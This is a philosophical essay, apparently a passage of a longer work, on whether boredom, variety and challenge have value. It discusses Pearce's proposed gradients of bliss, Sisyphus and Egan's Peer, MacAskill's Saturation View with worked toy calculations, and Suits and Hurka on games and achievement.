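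A dip to 82 would not be boredom, because it would not be unpleasant. It would be like the state of a child who is enjoying the swings but would rather be on the trampoline, who wants to move but isn't suffering. The difference matters most when moving is impossible. Someone stuck in a queue today has to put up with −2, whereas with Pearce's range they would be at 82.

Pearce also sketches how engineers might replace bodily pain with such a signal. Nerves that detect injury currently connect to cells that produce pain. Engineers could instead connect them to cells that produce slightly less pleasure than neighbouring cells, and an infant would learn to protect itself by seeking the greater pleasure.

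The signal could replace boredom only if it also changed with repetition. If carving a table leg feels like 98 both the first time and the thousandth, the carver can't tell from the feeling that he has learned all he can from the work. The feeling would have to fall to 90, then 80, as the work became stale. So engineers would have to keep the process that makes repeated pleasures fade, rather than disable it, and raise the level at which the fading stops. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every second could feel like the Creation, unless that feeling could vary in strength.

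### Why stop short of the maximum?

Anyone who accepts the first step of the hedonist argument should ask why the woman has to settle for 82 when she could have 100. Pearce replies, mostly on practical grounds, that creatures whose bliss never varied would have no motive to learn or raise children, and that others would outbreed them. In a passage that Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016) reproduces, he imagines people steering by "a multi-dimensional compass", which would be useless if its reading never changed.

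Pearce accepts that these reasons would no longer apply if machines took over all the deciding and maintenance. He calls varying levels of bliss a "more practical stopgap" than constant bliss and sees no guarantee that a superintelligent being would tolerate any dips. So for a strict hedonist, the pleasant signal, like boredom, is worth having only until something makes it unnecessary.

Pearce himself has less reason to seek 100, because he is a negative utilitarian, someone whose first aim is to reduce suffering. Once nobody feels anything below zero, that aim is met whether people live at 82 or at 100. In the interview with Raal, he offers those who want the maximum a compromise in which a complex civilisation would experience varying levels of bliss, surrounded by vast expanses of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce only pleasure.

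*Utopic Nightmares* reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that boredom helps drive scientific progress, but that once new technology improves life by less than the discomfort of boredom worsens it, people could edit boredom out or give themselves direct control over when they feel it.

A long future makes this moment arrive later than one might expect. Suppose boredom costs someone 2 points of happiness a year, and the discoveries it prompts in a year make every later year better by d points. With N years left, another year of boredom is worth it if

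d × N > 2

Someone with 50 years left needs an improvement of more than 0.04 points, while someone with a million years left needs only 0.000002. Small improvements that last can outweigh a fairly large annual loss, so in a very long life the trade would be bad only if progress stopped almost completely.

All this assumes that progress needs bored people. The *Utopic Nightmares* author says that an AI would do the searching for improvements, in the comments on *against against boredom*, the reply with the toy model of an agent stuck on a low hill. If so, boredom contributes nothing to progress, and people could drop it at once, however fast progress was going. One commenter answered that humans would then be like pets to the AI. That may be a good reason to dislike such a world, but keeping people bored would not make the AI need them.

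### Sisyphus and Peer

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and every time it reaches the top it rolls back down. In *Good and Evil* (1970), the American philosopher Richard Taylor imagines that the gods, out of a perverse kind of mercy, put something in Sisyphus's body that makes him long to roll stones. His days are the same as before, except that he now spends them doing what he most wants to do.

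Taylor points out that the labour still achieves nothing. He then asks whether an achievement would help, and imagines that the stones stay at the top and Sisyphus builds a beautiful temple out of them. Once it was finished, he would have nothing left to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor thinks would be boring. Taylor concludes that a life gets its meaning from the person's own will to do what they are doing. On this view, the gods gave Sisyphus's life meaning by making him want to roll the stones.

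Taylor approves of the gift because it makes Sisyphus want to roll the stone. A hedonist also approves, but only if Sisyphus enjoys rolling it. If he is like a rat that can't stop pressing a lever it gets no pleasure from, only Taylor has grounds for calling the gift a success.

The philosopher Susan Wolf replies to Taylor in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). She thinks a life is meaningful when a person loves something worth loving and engages with it positively. Sisyphus loves rolling a stone for ever, but the task isn't worth loving. She suggests the drug may have made him see something in the stones that isn't there, or dulled his mind until he can't see how futile the work is.

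Wolf's suggestions would give Sisyphus a reason to distrust his contentment, because better information or clearer thinking would end it. They are less convincing if he understands that nothing will come of the work and loves it anyway, as some people love swimming lengths. Wolf can still say the work isn't worthy of his devotion, but that judgment depends on a standard of worth that Taylor rejects. Even if she is right, it doesn't follow that the gods should have left him miserable, because she treats meaning and happiness as different goods, and the drug can provide happiness without meaning. Boredom also could never have led him to anything better, since he can't leave the hill.

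Peer, the table-leg carver in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), can stop whenever he likes. If he were bored, he could go back to mathematics or try something new, so he may lose something by being content that Sisyphus would not. Peer also doesn't need an audience. When he proved new results in group theory, it didn't bother him that no other mathematician would ever hear of them.

Peer's exoself is a substitute for boredom of a sort, but it works at random, so it might pull him away from a theorem the day before he proved it and then leave him carving for a century. With Pearce's signal, carving would feel less good as it became repetitive. Peer is therefore a poor example of Pearce's proposal, and people who find Peer horrifying may be reacting partly to the random timing.

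A hedonist would find nothing wrong with Peer's life, because each of his vocations absorbed and satisfied him completely. By the same reasoning, if they all felt equally good, he never needed to switch, and making more table legs would have been as good for him as the comic operas or the 67 years of neuroscience.

### Whether people would heed a gentler warning

The most obvious objection is that people without boredom would stay in situations they ought to leave. This is a serious objection to removing boredom without replacing it. Bostrom's proposed exoskin would serve the function of bodily pain, but he told Power that the problem is "much more complex" for psychological pain. He thinks Pearce's aim is feasible in the long run but advises people to go slowly.

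Pearce's version keeps a warning, but people might not act on it. The formula above assumes that a brain constantly compares all its options. Real people often look for alternatives only when what they have falls below some threshold of "good enough". If that threshold stayed where it is now, 82 would be so far above it that nobody would ever leave the puzzle. Engineers would have to raise the threshold along with everything else, and nobody knows whether a brain at 82 would then search as hard as one at −2.

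Pearce expects that it would, since very happy people tend to be energetic and take on difficult things, while depressed people give up. But he knows that some people with elevated mood also make reckless decisions, as in mania. Hyperthymic people, who are unusually cheerful all their lives without being manic, would be a better test. He told Raal that studying them could show both the benefits and the pitfalls of a society of such people.

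Pearce also admits that a painless signal might not do everything an unpleasant one does, because unpleasantness could be essential to "certain critical acts of judgement or discernment", or to honest self-examination. A novelist rereading a weak chapter may need to find it tedious before she will cut it, and a reading of 76 may not be enough. Pearce grants that fewer people would want his programme if so. The objection from lost warnings therefore defeats crude removal as things stand, but it defeats Pearce's version only if unpleasantness is irreplaceable.

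The psychiatrist Bruce Charlton raised a related objection with Power. He thinks a society that kept its citizens less happy and more driven would overwhelm one that made them as happy as possible. Pearce answered that happy creatures are harder to dominate, and mentioned low-ranking rats that stop accepting their place when researchers give them Prozac. Charlton agreed that happy people can be driven but held to his prediction. His prediction is a good one for a society at constant maximum bliss, but Pearce proposes a range of happiness. Charlton would need to show that misery produces some drive that a drop from 95 to 75 could not, and he told Power nothing that shows this.

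### Getting stuck

People who never feel restless might settle for a mediocre way of life and stay there. HedWeb's *Objections*, a page on Pearce's website, gives three answers to this worry. First, evolution has produced so much misery that even a mediocre paradise would be a great improvement. Second, people could also get stuck without any editing of the brain. Third, the changes Pearce favours would strengthen dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, and stronger dopamine makes people find more kinds of activity rewarding.

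The first answer is persuasive for people in agony or despair, who have little to lose, but less so for someone whose main complaint is a dull afternoon, since they would be risking a lot to fix a small problem. The third is the most relevant to boredom, but the evidence for it is indirect. Pearce notes that drugs which block dopamine make people less interested in new things. This doesn't show that extra dopamine would lead them to search in useful places, and the rats that had plenty of stimulation in the same system did nothing but press their levers. He concludes, fairly, that his approach would reduce the risk of getting stuck without eliminating it.

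The risk remains because a happy person who always moves towards greater happiness can still get stuck in a life that no small change would improve, even though a very different life would be better. Repeated pleasures fade, which pushes people out of such a life, but in Pearce's version this happens only if engineers deliberately preserve the fading. His people would then be about as well protected as people are now, but otherwise the objection applies to them as much as to anyone whose boredom has simply been deleted.

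The *Utopic Nightmares* author first said that future people would understand their emotions well enough to recognise a low hill. After a critic replied that they could only recognise one by walking far enough away from it, he gave a bolder answer in the comments on *against against boredom*. He said that people with full control over their experience could "redefine the space" so that wherever they stood was as high as it was possible to be. This solves the problem for a hedonist, for whom the height of the hill is how good it feels, but for anyone else it makes the hill feel higher without raising it.

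### Better feelings without a better life

The remaining objection is that what a life contains matters, as well as how it feels. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Stock said real science could not compete because the pills would be so much more fun. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

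A hedonist would say that Yudkowsky is turning down a better life for no reason, since the pill would leave out nothing that he could miss. Pearce adds that it makes little sense to call chemical happiness false, because all happiness depends on chemistry. That is true, but Yudkowsky can accept that the joy would be real, because he objects to the lack of discovery. A commenter on *Utopic Nightmares* took the same position. The post's author asked whether he would accept the thrill of discovery directly if there were nothing left to discover, and he said he would rather die.

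Pearce's programme avoids part of this objection, because a scientist would still make real discoveries and would enjoy them more than anyone does now. He told Raal that once people have met their duties to others, he sees nothing wrong with their retiring into Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience on demand. But raising everyone's usual level of happiness doesn't require such a machine.

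It also leaves open which activities should feel best. Yudkowsky could accept all of Pearce's technology and set it to give 100 for learning something new and 70 for making another thousand table legs. He could then pursue novelty without pain. Peer could set his to give 100 for both. If machines kept them both safe, a hedonist would have to say that Peer had chosen better, because he would never drop below 100. Neither would ever be bored, so Pearce's technology can't settle whether the hedonist is right.

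## The view that variety matters even if nobody is bored

Someone could accept Pearce's whole programme and still think that Peer has a poor life. On this middle position, the feeling of boredom has no value of its own, so people may get rid of it if they can do so safely, but repetition makes a life or a world worse whether or not anybody minds it. The position relies on Bostrom's distinction between boredom and boringness in *Deep Utopia*. Calum Chace explains in his review of the book that Bostrom's imagined utopians have "autopotency", the ability to modify their own mental states. They could use it to abolish boredom but not boringness, and Bostrom's example is the contented Peer.

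### What editing a mind can't change

Boringness depends on what a person already knows as well as on what their life contains. Bostrom's point would be plainly right if only the contents mattered, but technology could also change what the person knows. Suppose a woman reads her favourite novel every week and erases her memory of it every Sunday night. Each reading is new to her, and she learns as much from it as she did the first time. She has kept the novel from being boring without altering her feelings, yet she repeats the same week fifty-two times a year. Forgetting gives her novelty but not variety, so anyone who thinks she is losing something must value either variety or keeping what one has learned.

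People could also change their standards for what is interesting. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes Bostrom's suggestion that people who live long enough to exhaust every possible kind of art could slightly alter their criteria whenever they run out. He allows this because he wants the art only to reassure people that they aren't cheating, and doesn't require it to be interesting in itself. A small change may be harmless, as when a listener comes to care about tuning and notices existing differences between two recordings. But someone who kept changing the criteria could end up like Peer, counting yet another table leg as interesting.

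### Why people prize what is interesting

Bostrom also asks why people care about interestingness. His first answer, the learning and exploration hypothesis, is that people seek out new information and varied challenges because doing so helped their ancestors acquire useful knowledge and skills. This resembles Yudkowsky's evolutionary account. Bostrom uses the term "intrinsified" for wants that began as means and came to be valued for themselves, as the love of money does in Mill's account. He compares them to flywheels, which keep an engine turning between pushes.

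This hypothesis is a problem for anyone who thinks variety matters across a whole world. An instinct for learning would make a woman want new things for herself, but it would give her no reason to care whether two strangers in a distant city lead the same life, since she learns nothing from either of them. Yet Bayesian Investor notes that Bostrom asks whether astronomical populations, as well as very long lives, would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. These worries are separate, because in a population of trillions someone could have a constantly surprising life that was almost identical to a million others without ever finding out.

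The LessWrong essay *God Mode is Boring* compares two imaginary worlds to show that people value variety even when nobody is bored. In the first, a hundred thousand monks enjoy the deepest meditative bliss and nothing ever happens. In the second, trillions of people spread across a galaxy produce great art, political intrigue, slavery and misery, and their average happiness is barely above zero. The essay suggests that most people would prefer the second world to exist, though they might not choose to live there. That is a guess, and even if it is correct, wanting a world to exist without wanting to live in it sounds like a reader's wish for a good plot. The essay also calls interestingness "a luxury good", because a person in a torture chamber only wants to get out.

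### Wholes that are worth more than their parts

Philosophers have a general way of saying that variety adds value. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* that some wholes are "organic unities", whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. If A and B are two good things, then

V(A and B) can be more or less than V(A) + V(B)

Franz Brentano, a philosopher of the generation before Moore, had an idea about variety that fits this pattern. Roderick Chisholm explains in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986) that, for Brentano, combining two dissimilar goods is better, other things being equal, than combining two similar ones. Suppose that looking at a fine painting, looking at a second, very similar painting, and hearing a fine song are each worth 10. Simple addition gives 20 for any two of them. On Brentano's principle, the painting and the song together are worth more than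 the two paintings, perhaps 22. The extra 2 belongs to the pair rather than to either experience.

"Other things being equal" means that the viewer enjoys the second painting as much as the first. This rules out a sceptic's suspicion that the second is worth less than 10 because the viewer has had enough of paintings. But real people nearly always tire a little of more of the same, so someone who judges the case may be responding to a loss of enjoyment that the example excludes.

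Thomas Hurka defends a related ideal in *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987), arguing that a balance of different goods can make a life better than concentration on one. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose we score a life by adding the square roots of the amounts of each good in it. A person with 16 units of knowledge and 16 of friendship scores 4 + 4 = 8, while a person with 32 units of knowledge and no friendship scores about 5.7. But a violinist who gives up everything else might reach 100 units of musical achievement and score 10, so someone who values balance could still advise the violinist to keep practising.

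Brentano's and Hurka's ideas are easiest to accept when applied to one person's experiences. An older religious tradition extended the same thought to the universe to explain why a perfect God would make worms as well as angels. Aquinas held that a universe of angels and other things is better than one of angels alone, even though an angel is better than a stone. Leibniz, in his *Theodicy* (1710), doubted that anyone would think it reasonable to own a thousand finely bound copies of Virgil.

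The other 999 copies are useless to a man who already has one, but if he gives them to 999 households that have none, each copy is as useful as his own. Leibniz's library shows that repetition is wasteful when one person has to use all the copies, not that anything is wrong when a thousand people each have the same good thing.

### How the Saturation View works

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) presents the most detailed modern theory of this kind. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the paper, which is still a draft, from joint work with Christian Tarsney. The theory belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different people or different numbers of people. MacAskill starts from the total view, on which the value of a world is the sum of the wellbeing in it. He thinks the arguments for this view are fairly strong, but he dislikes its implication that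 we should create a monoculture, with as many copies as possible of the mind that produces the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources. If digital minds are possible, a future civilisation could do this.

MacAskill asks readers to compare two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has an excellent life and no two lives are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Variety is better, but two widely accepted principles imply that Homogeneity is better. Suppose Variety contains three people, with wellbeing of 8, 9 and 10.

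1. Raise everyone to 10. Two people gain and nobody loses, so by the Pareto principle the world gets better.
2. Replace the three people with three copies of the best-off one, all still at 10. The wellbeing levels haven't changed, so by the principle of anonymity the new world is equally good.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

Anyone who agrees with MacAskill has to give up one of these principles. He rejects both as general rules and keeps weaker versions for comparing worlds that contain the same types of life or experience.

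To build a theory that favours Variety, MacAskill arranges all possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. An experience's type might include whether it is visual or auditory, joyful or calm, and what it is about. It doesn't include how good the experience is. Each actual experience adds "intensity" to its own place in the landscape and to places nearby, and a better experience adds more. A saturation function then converts intensity into "illumination", which rises more slowly as intensity increases and never goes above a ceiling. MacAskill pictures lamps shining on a colour wheel, where the first few red lamps make the red part much brighter but the millionth makes almost no difference.

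If the landscape has a limited number of regions, the value of a world that contains only good experiences is

V = c₁φ(I₁) + c₂φ(I₂) + … + cₘφ(Iₘ)

where I is the intensity in a region, φ is the saturation function, which runs from 0 to 1, and c is the most that the region can contribute. By default, MacAskill calculates bad experiences in the same way and subtracts them.

The draft includes a toy version with nine regions in a three-by-three grid. Each c is 1, and φ(x) = x/(x + 1). Consider an experience with wellbeing 6 whose type is in the middle of the top row. It spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and the five cells that touch it, so each of the six has intensity 1 and illumination ½, and the world is worth 3. Adding a copy raises the intensity in those cells to 2 and the world's value to 4. If the second experience has the same wellbeing but its type is in the middle of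 the bottom row, the two share only three cells, and the world is worth 5. However many copies of the first experience are added, the total stays below 6, whereas a varied world can approach 9.

A simpler calculation than MacAskill and Tarsney's formula illustrates how much the shape of the curve matters. Suppose n copies of one type of life are worth 100(1 − 0.5ⁿ). The first is then worth 50, the second adds 25, and ten copies are worth about 99.9 in total. Ten lives that are nothing like each other are worth 500. If every life counted as 50 regardless of similarity, both groups would be worth 500.

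This curve is much steeper than anything MacAskill has in mind. In a later post answering readers of *The Saturation View*, MacAskill writes that a perfect copy adds almost as much value as the original. The last column of the table uses a gentler curve, 1,000,000(1 − 0.99995ⁿ), on which the first life is again worth 50.

| World | Simple total | Steep curve | Gentle curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies | 500 | 99.9 | 499.9 |
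| 10 different lives | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 100,000 copies | 5,000,000 | 100 | about 993,000 |
| 100,000 different lives | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |

On the gentle curve, variety hardly matters among ten lives but matters enormously among a hundred thousand. A reader of the Forethought newsletter who has an identical twin asked whether he now has less moral worth than other people. On this curve, one near-copy makes practically no difference to what his life adds to the world. The theory also ranks worlds rather than assigning rights, so it doesn't follow that anyone may treat a twin worse.

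### What the ceiling is for

MacAskill wants a ceiling partly because it solves other problems for the total view. The best known is the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Another is fanaticism, in which a minuscule chance of a sufficiently enormous benefit is better than a guaranteed very good outcome. A ceiling limits how large that benefit can be. If a guaranteed outcome is worth a tenth of the highest possible value, a gamble that otherwise yields nothing needs at least a one-in-ten chance of success to be as good.

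Diminishing returns alone would not put a ceiling on value. As one newsletter reader pointed out, a logarithm also rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, so a large enough population of barely good lives would eventually outweigh a smaller population of better ones. MacAskill's independent reason for a ceiling is that there are only so many kinds of experience worth having, but nobody knows whether that is true.

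The ceiling isn't enough to block the Repugnant Conclusion either, because barely good lives might be varied enough to cover nearly the whole landscape. MacAskill therefore assumes that they can cover only a small part of it. This assumption has some support, since some experiences, such as creative insight, don't seem to have a barely pleasant version. But a life could combine creative insight with enough misery to be barely worth living overall. MacAskill's preferred answer is to apply the theory to experiences rather than to whole lives. He accepts that a vast population of such lives could then be better than a smaller population of excellent ones, but he doesn't find this repugnant.

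*God Mode is Boring* argues instead that Parfit's imagined world of people living on Muzak and potatoes repels us mainly because it is monotonous. MacAskill also suspects that the monotony contributes. To test this, we can imagine trillions of barely good lives that differ wildly from one another. If that world still seems worse than a small world of excellent lives, monotony was not the main problem. If lack of variety fully explained our reaction, MacAskill would not need his extra assumption about barely good lives.

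### From one life to a population

MacAskill asks people who don't share his preference for Variety to imagine choosing between an extremely long life full of different wonderful experiences and one that replays the best moment forever. He expects many people to choose the first even if neither life would ever bore them. Utilitarians generally think that the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance. So if variety is good within a life, he argues, it should be good across lives too.

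But people can want a varied life for several reasons. A woman may want to understand many things, to watch her children grow up, and to look back on a life with some shape to it. These reasons all depend on one person living through all the parts, and nobody lives all the lives in a population. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Saturation View* similarly argues that people judge a life as a whole, rather than just piling as many good things into it as they can, but have less reason to judge a world this way.

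Another commenter there suggests a better test. He imagines choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either before. He would pick the amazing one, and if he faced the same choice every day, this reasoning would have him repeat it for ever. This case is closer to a population, since the copies in Homogeneity don't remember each other's lives either. When someone objected that repetition would spoil the experience, he answered that a film is less enjoyable the twentieth time because the viewer knows what is going to happen. He is only one person, and others might want variety even in a life they would keep forgetting. The analogy depends on that preference, and the ordinary version of the choice, in which people remember their earlier experiences, doesn't isolate it.

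MacAskill could reply that the difference between one life and many matters less than it seems to. He suggests that, morally speaking, perhaps "we are all living one life". But he acknowledges that doubts about the boundaries between people can lead us either to treat everyone as part of a single person, which supports variety, or to treat every moment as separate, which leads back to the total view. The analogy works only for someone who already treats everyone as part of a single person.

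The draft has two arguments that don't depend on the analogy. MacAskill describes a moment more wonderful than anything anyone has yet experienced, which never happens because a very slightly better moment uses up all the resources. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. It sounds like one, but the LessWrong commenter who would choose the amazing experience says the sense of loss could come from how useful new experiences normally are. The story doesn't rule this out.

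MacAskill also observes that the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. Part of the reason is surely that the first explorers had no map and didn't know whether they would survive. If two teams had reached the Pole by equally hard routes without knowing about each other, the second team's achievement would not obviously be smaller. His example of Michelangelo's *David* is stronger, because a perfect replica seems less important than the original. But Michelangelo had to invent the original, and a person who is a copy, unlike a replica of a statue, still has a whole life to live.

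### What a copy loses by being a copy

Elliott Thornley, who commented on the newsletter, thinks that Homogeneity is obviously better, because moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and nobody better off. In the example above, two people drop from 10 to 9 and 8, and Thornley asks what anyone could say to them, given that they can't see the resulting variety. He quotes Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that the question to ask about a utopia is "How good is it to live in?" rather than how interesting it is to look at.

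MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about what is good for each person. He adds that a strict ban on such claims would also exclude the view that art or the natural environment has value apart from anyone's wellbeing. He is right, so people who hold that view would have to give it up to use Thornley's objection. But his reply gives no reason for someone who thinks only wellbeing counts to change their mind.

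He also compares the people in Variety to moments in a life. If someone chooses a varied life, it is no objection that one day is very good but not the best possible, because the life as a whole is richer. But the person who lives that day also gets the other days, while the person at 8 in Variety gets only her own life, so this reply again requires thinking of everyone as one person.

Several readers tried to defend Variety without treating variety as a final value. One argued that the copies would be worse off than MacAskill supposes, because they would either be deceived about having friends unlike themselves or have nobody different to meet. This is a good objection to the example for anyone who thinks wellbeing includes real relationships. But a reader responding to MacAskill's later post pointed out that one could copy a whole community instead. A universe of identical, improved Earths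 would have plenty of friendship and variety on every planet, and that reader didn't find it obviously worse than a universe where the planets differed.

This case is useful because it removes much of the bleakness from Homogeneity. Each Earth could have jazz, Gregorian chant and people who argue about which is better. Anyone who thinks variety between lives has great final value should still regard a billion such planets as a terrible waste. People who don't see it as a waste probably disliked Homogeneity because they imagined a single thin life repeated.

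### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

Philosophers call a theory separable if its ranking of two options doesn't depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected. The total view is separable, but the Saturation View isn't, because it makes the value of a new life depend on how many similar lives there are, including lives that nobody alive can affect. Parents who wonder whether having a child would make the world better might therefore have to ask what life was like in ancient Egypt, or in another galaxy.

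MacAskill accepts this, since no theory can value variety across lives while ignoring what the other lives are like. He thinks the effects would be small in practice, because each experience covers only a tiny part of the landscape and so most lives don't affect one another's value. The gentle curve means that even very similar lives have almost no effect until there are huge numbers of them. If trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society already existed, he thinks that would be a good reason to create something else. His reply is fair for populations of ordinary size.

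The view that variety matters works less well if the universe is infinite. Every kind of experience might then already exist infinitely many times, so nothing anyone did could add value by adding variety. One newsletter reader concludes that people could murder one another without making the world any worse. The total view, which adds up everyone's happiness, has a similar problem, since adding a happy life to an infinite amount of happiness leaves the amount infinite.

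MacAskill's preferred solution is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, quantities greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. An extra happy life in a fully lit region would then make the world infinitesimally better. This gives the right ranking and may also give reasonable practical advice. Someone who thinks there is any ordinary chance that the universe is not saturated should act on that chance, because any ordinary amount of value outweighs an infinitesimal. But the solution also has the strange implication that saving a child from drowning does almost no good if the universe is infinite.

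The same reader gives another example, a choice between moving infinitely many people from miserable lives to perfect bliss and letting one person eat the first M&M in history. If the region for that kind of bliss is full and the region for M&Ms is dark, the theory can rank the M&M higher. MacAskill can reply that a small pleasure gives off very little light and that such full regions are extremely unusual, but the ranking still follows from the theory in a world that has them.

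### Worlds that already contain great suffering

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his theory comes from very bad worlds. If suffering saturates as happiness does, additional suffering matters less the more there already is of the same kind. On a negative version of the earlier steep curve, the first torture victim makes the world worse by 50, but the eleventh similar victim makes it worse by only about 0.05. Creating that eleventh victim together with one mildly pleasant new life worth 1 would then improve the world. The gentle curve has the same result, but only once there are far more victims.

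One LessWrong commenter concludes from this that if farm animals' experiences are less varied than human ones, factory farming could be less bad than people who simply add up the suffering believe. It would still be just as bad for each caged animal.

The alternative is to let suffering add up without limit and apply saturation only to good things. Fanaticism then returns, because a tiny chance of enough suffering outweighs any possible paradise. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a critique of the draft, concludes that there is no third option. MacAskill largely agrees but points out that the problem isn't specific to theories of variety. Any theory that limits how bad a world can be and requires maximising expected value will sometimes imply that people should add suffering to a world that already has an enormous amount.

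He is also unsure whether variety makes suffering worse. In the draft, he compares a hell where everyone undergoes a different torture with one where everyone undergoes the worst of those tortures, and he has a weak intuition that the varied hell is worse. Many people won't share it, since everyone in the uniform hell suffers at least as much. MacAskill later suggested that bad experiences might all count as a single type, so variety among them would make no difference and the varied hell would be no worse. But the eleventh victim would still count for almost nothing if suffering saturates.

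If people value variety among joys but not among torments, variety can't be good simply because it is variety. It may be good only among things already worth having, as Brentano's principle about combining goods would suggest. Or people may prefer variety for the enjoyment and learning it usually brings, which would also explain why they don't prefer it among torments.

### Who draws the map

Nobody can use the theory to compare two varied worlds without first deciding which experiences are similar. MacAskill says the landscape is, for now, a mathematical structure chosen to give plausible results, and he leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could replace it. Cosmos Institute objects that the theorist is then building his own intuitions into the landscape and presenting them as the result of a calculation. It also argues that nobody can chart the landscape in advance, because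 people learn which lives are worth living by trying them. It takes from Wilhelm von Humboldt and Mill's *On Liberty* the view that variety is valuable because it leads to discovery.

This is a strong case for variety now, while there is so much left to find out. But it values variety only as a means to discovery, so it would give no reason to prefer Variety to Homogeneity once people had made all the discoveries that matter. The complaint about intuitions is also less damaging than it sounds, because ethical theorists commonly adjust principles to fit judgements about cases, as Rawls recommended. The danger is that MacAskill can always change how he sorts things into types when a case counts against his view, as he does when he suggests treating all suffering as one type.

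The view also depends on how large a difference between lives must be to count. If tiny differences count, the best future might contain trillions of nearly identical lives that differ in the colour of a cushion. MacAskill avoids this by treating near-copies almost exactly like copies. But if only large differences count, one rich life that includes friendship, scholarship, sport and art might cover most of what matters, and copying it would lose little. A newsletter reader who raised this problem asked whether the world would need a separate life for a monk who makes only one kind of painting.

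A reader called Vitalik raised a similar difficulty about inequality. In a world of people with equally good, ordinary lives, the theory might favour giving any extra resources to one person, because the world doesn't yet contain a tycoon. MacAskill answers that being better off doesn't put someone in a new type, and that inequality is never an improvement when variety stays the same. The theory could therefore favour creating a tycoon only if the tycoon's life were different in kind. But a life of private islands and hostile takeovers probably is, so whoever decides which lives count as different types also decides how much inequality the theory allows.

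Exact copies belong in the same place on any reasonable map of experiences, so the verdict against a universe of exact copies doesn't depend on how the map is drawn, but most other verdicts do. MacAskill thinks that even a future full of joyful and very different human lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave out the experiences of AIs and alien kinds of mind. If human experience took up most of the map, the same future could be close to the best possible.

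## The view that challenge is good in itself

Everyone in MacAskill's Variety might have a different and excellent life and still leave anything hard to machines. Some philosophers think such lives would lack something, because they think doing difficult things has final value. Plenty of people walk up mountains that have a cable car to the top, although they could enjoy the same view without getting out of breath. Their choice would be a strange mistake if difficulty were only a drawback.

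### What makes something a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

1. The player has a goal that makes sense without the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or standing on a summit. Suits calls this the prelusory goal. As he puts it in a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, winning is different because it "can be described only in terms of the game".
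2. Rules forbid the easiest ways of reaching the goal. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a climber may not take the cable car.
3. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. Suits calls this the lusory attitude.

A woman who walks past the cable car ticket office because she wants to climb the mountain is therefore playing a game. A man who follows her up at the same speed to fetch his phone from the summit café is not playing a game if the cable car is closed and he would much rather ride.

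Before there was a cable car, a shepherd who walked up to fetch his sheep was working, since walking was the easiest way to get there. Once he could ride the cable car, the same walk became a game if he chose it for its own sake.

### What people who lacked nothing would do

Suits's title refers to Aesop's fable, in which an ant works all summer while a grasshopper plays and then starves. Suits defends the grasshopper by imagining a utopia where people can instantly get anything they want. His argument is roughly as follows.

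1. In utopia, nobody needs to do anything for the sake of its results.
2. So people there do only what they value for its own sake.
3. Anyone who still wants to strive for something has to refuse the easy way of getting it, and that is playing a game.
4. So playing games would be everyone's main activity, and it is the highest good.

One of Suits's utopians builds houses by carpentry, although he could order them up by telepathy, because carpentry takes more skill.

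The last step is the weakest. Friends who talk all evening or listen to a string quartet do something for its own sake without refusing any easier method. Even if games were the only thing left to do, that might be because utopia had already provided everything better than games. Hurka, who defends well-rounded lives, admires the definition but rejects this conclusion. Hurka (2019) counts pleasure, understanding and love among the other things that make a life good.

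The philosopher Gwen Bradford draws a more modest conclusion from a similar utopia. According to Dunkle's *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019), Bradford supposes that people there could also take a pill to stop being bored, and she expects that they would still give themselves challenges. If so, difficulty must attract them for some reason other than escaping boredom. But her prediction may hold only for people who grew up needing effort. They could love difficulty as Mill's miser loves coins, which would show only that they wanted it for its own sake, not that it is good in itself.

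Hurka thinks Suits's utopia would also lose something. Its inhabitants could play at medicine by following all of today's procedures, but no patient would need them, because pressing a button would cure the patient anyway. Similarly, a climber who carries medicine to a mountain hut does some good that she can't do once the cable car delivers it. Bostrom's artificial purpose would give her something to strive for, but it would not restore that good unless somebody depended on her success.

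### Seventeen points for the climb

Hurka makes his own case for difficulty in *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers in which he and Tasioulas disagree. He first points out that people call something an achievement only when it is hard. Tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless a disability makes it difficult, and building up a business is a greater achievement than making one sale.

Hurka's other argument starts from Nozick's experience machine. Someone on the machine may believe that she is climbing Everest, but she has no real connection to the world. He thinks people can have this connection through knowledge, when their beliefs match the world, or through achievement, when they make the world match a goal through more than luck. He thinks the best knowledge explains many other facts and, by analogy, the best achievement combines many smaller ones to serve one goal.

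To illustrate this, Hurka gives 1 point for every goal a person reaches, plus 1 for each other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose the climber has to cross a glacier and then a ridge to get to the summit. To cross the glacier, she has to find a safe line and get over a crevasse. To cross the ridge, she has to fix a rope and judge the wind. The four small tasks score 1 each, the glacier and the ridge score 3 each, and the summit scores 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected tasks would score only 7. A cable-car passenger who buys a ticket and reaches the summit scores 3 in total.

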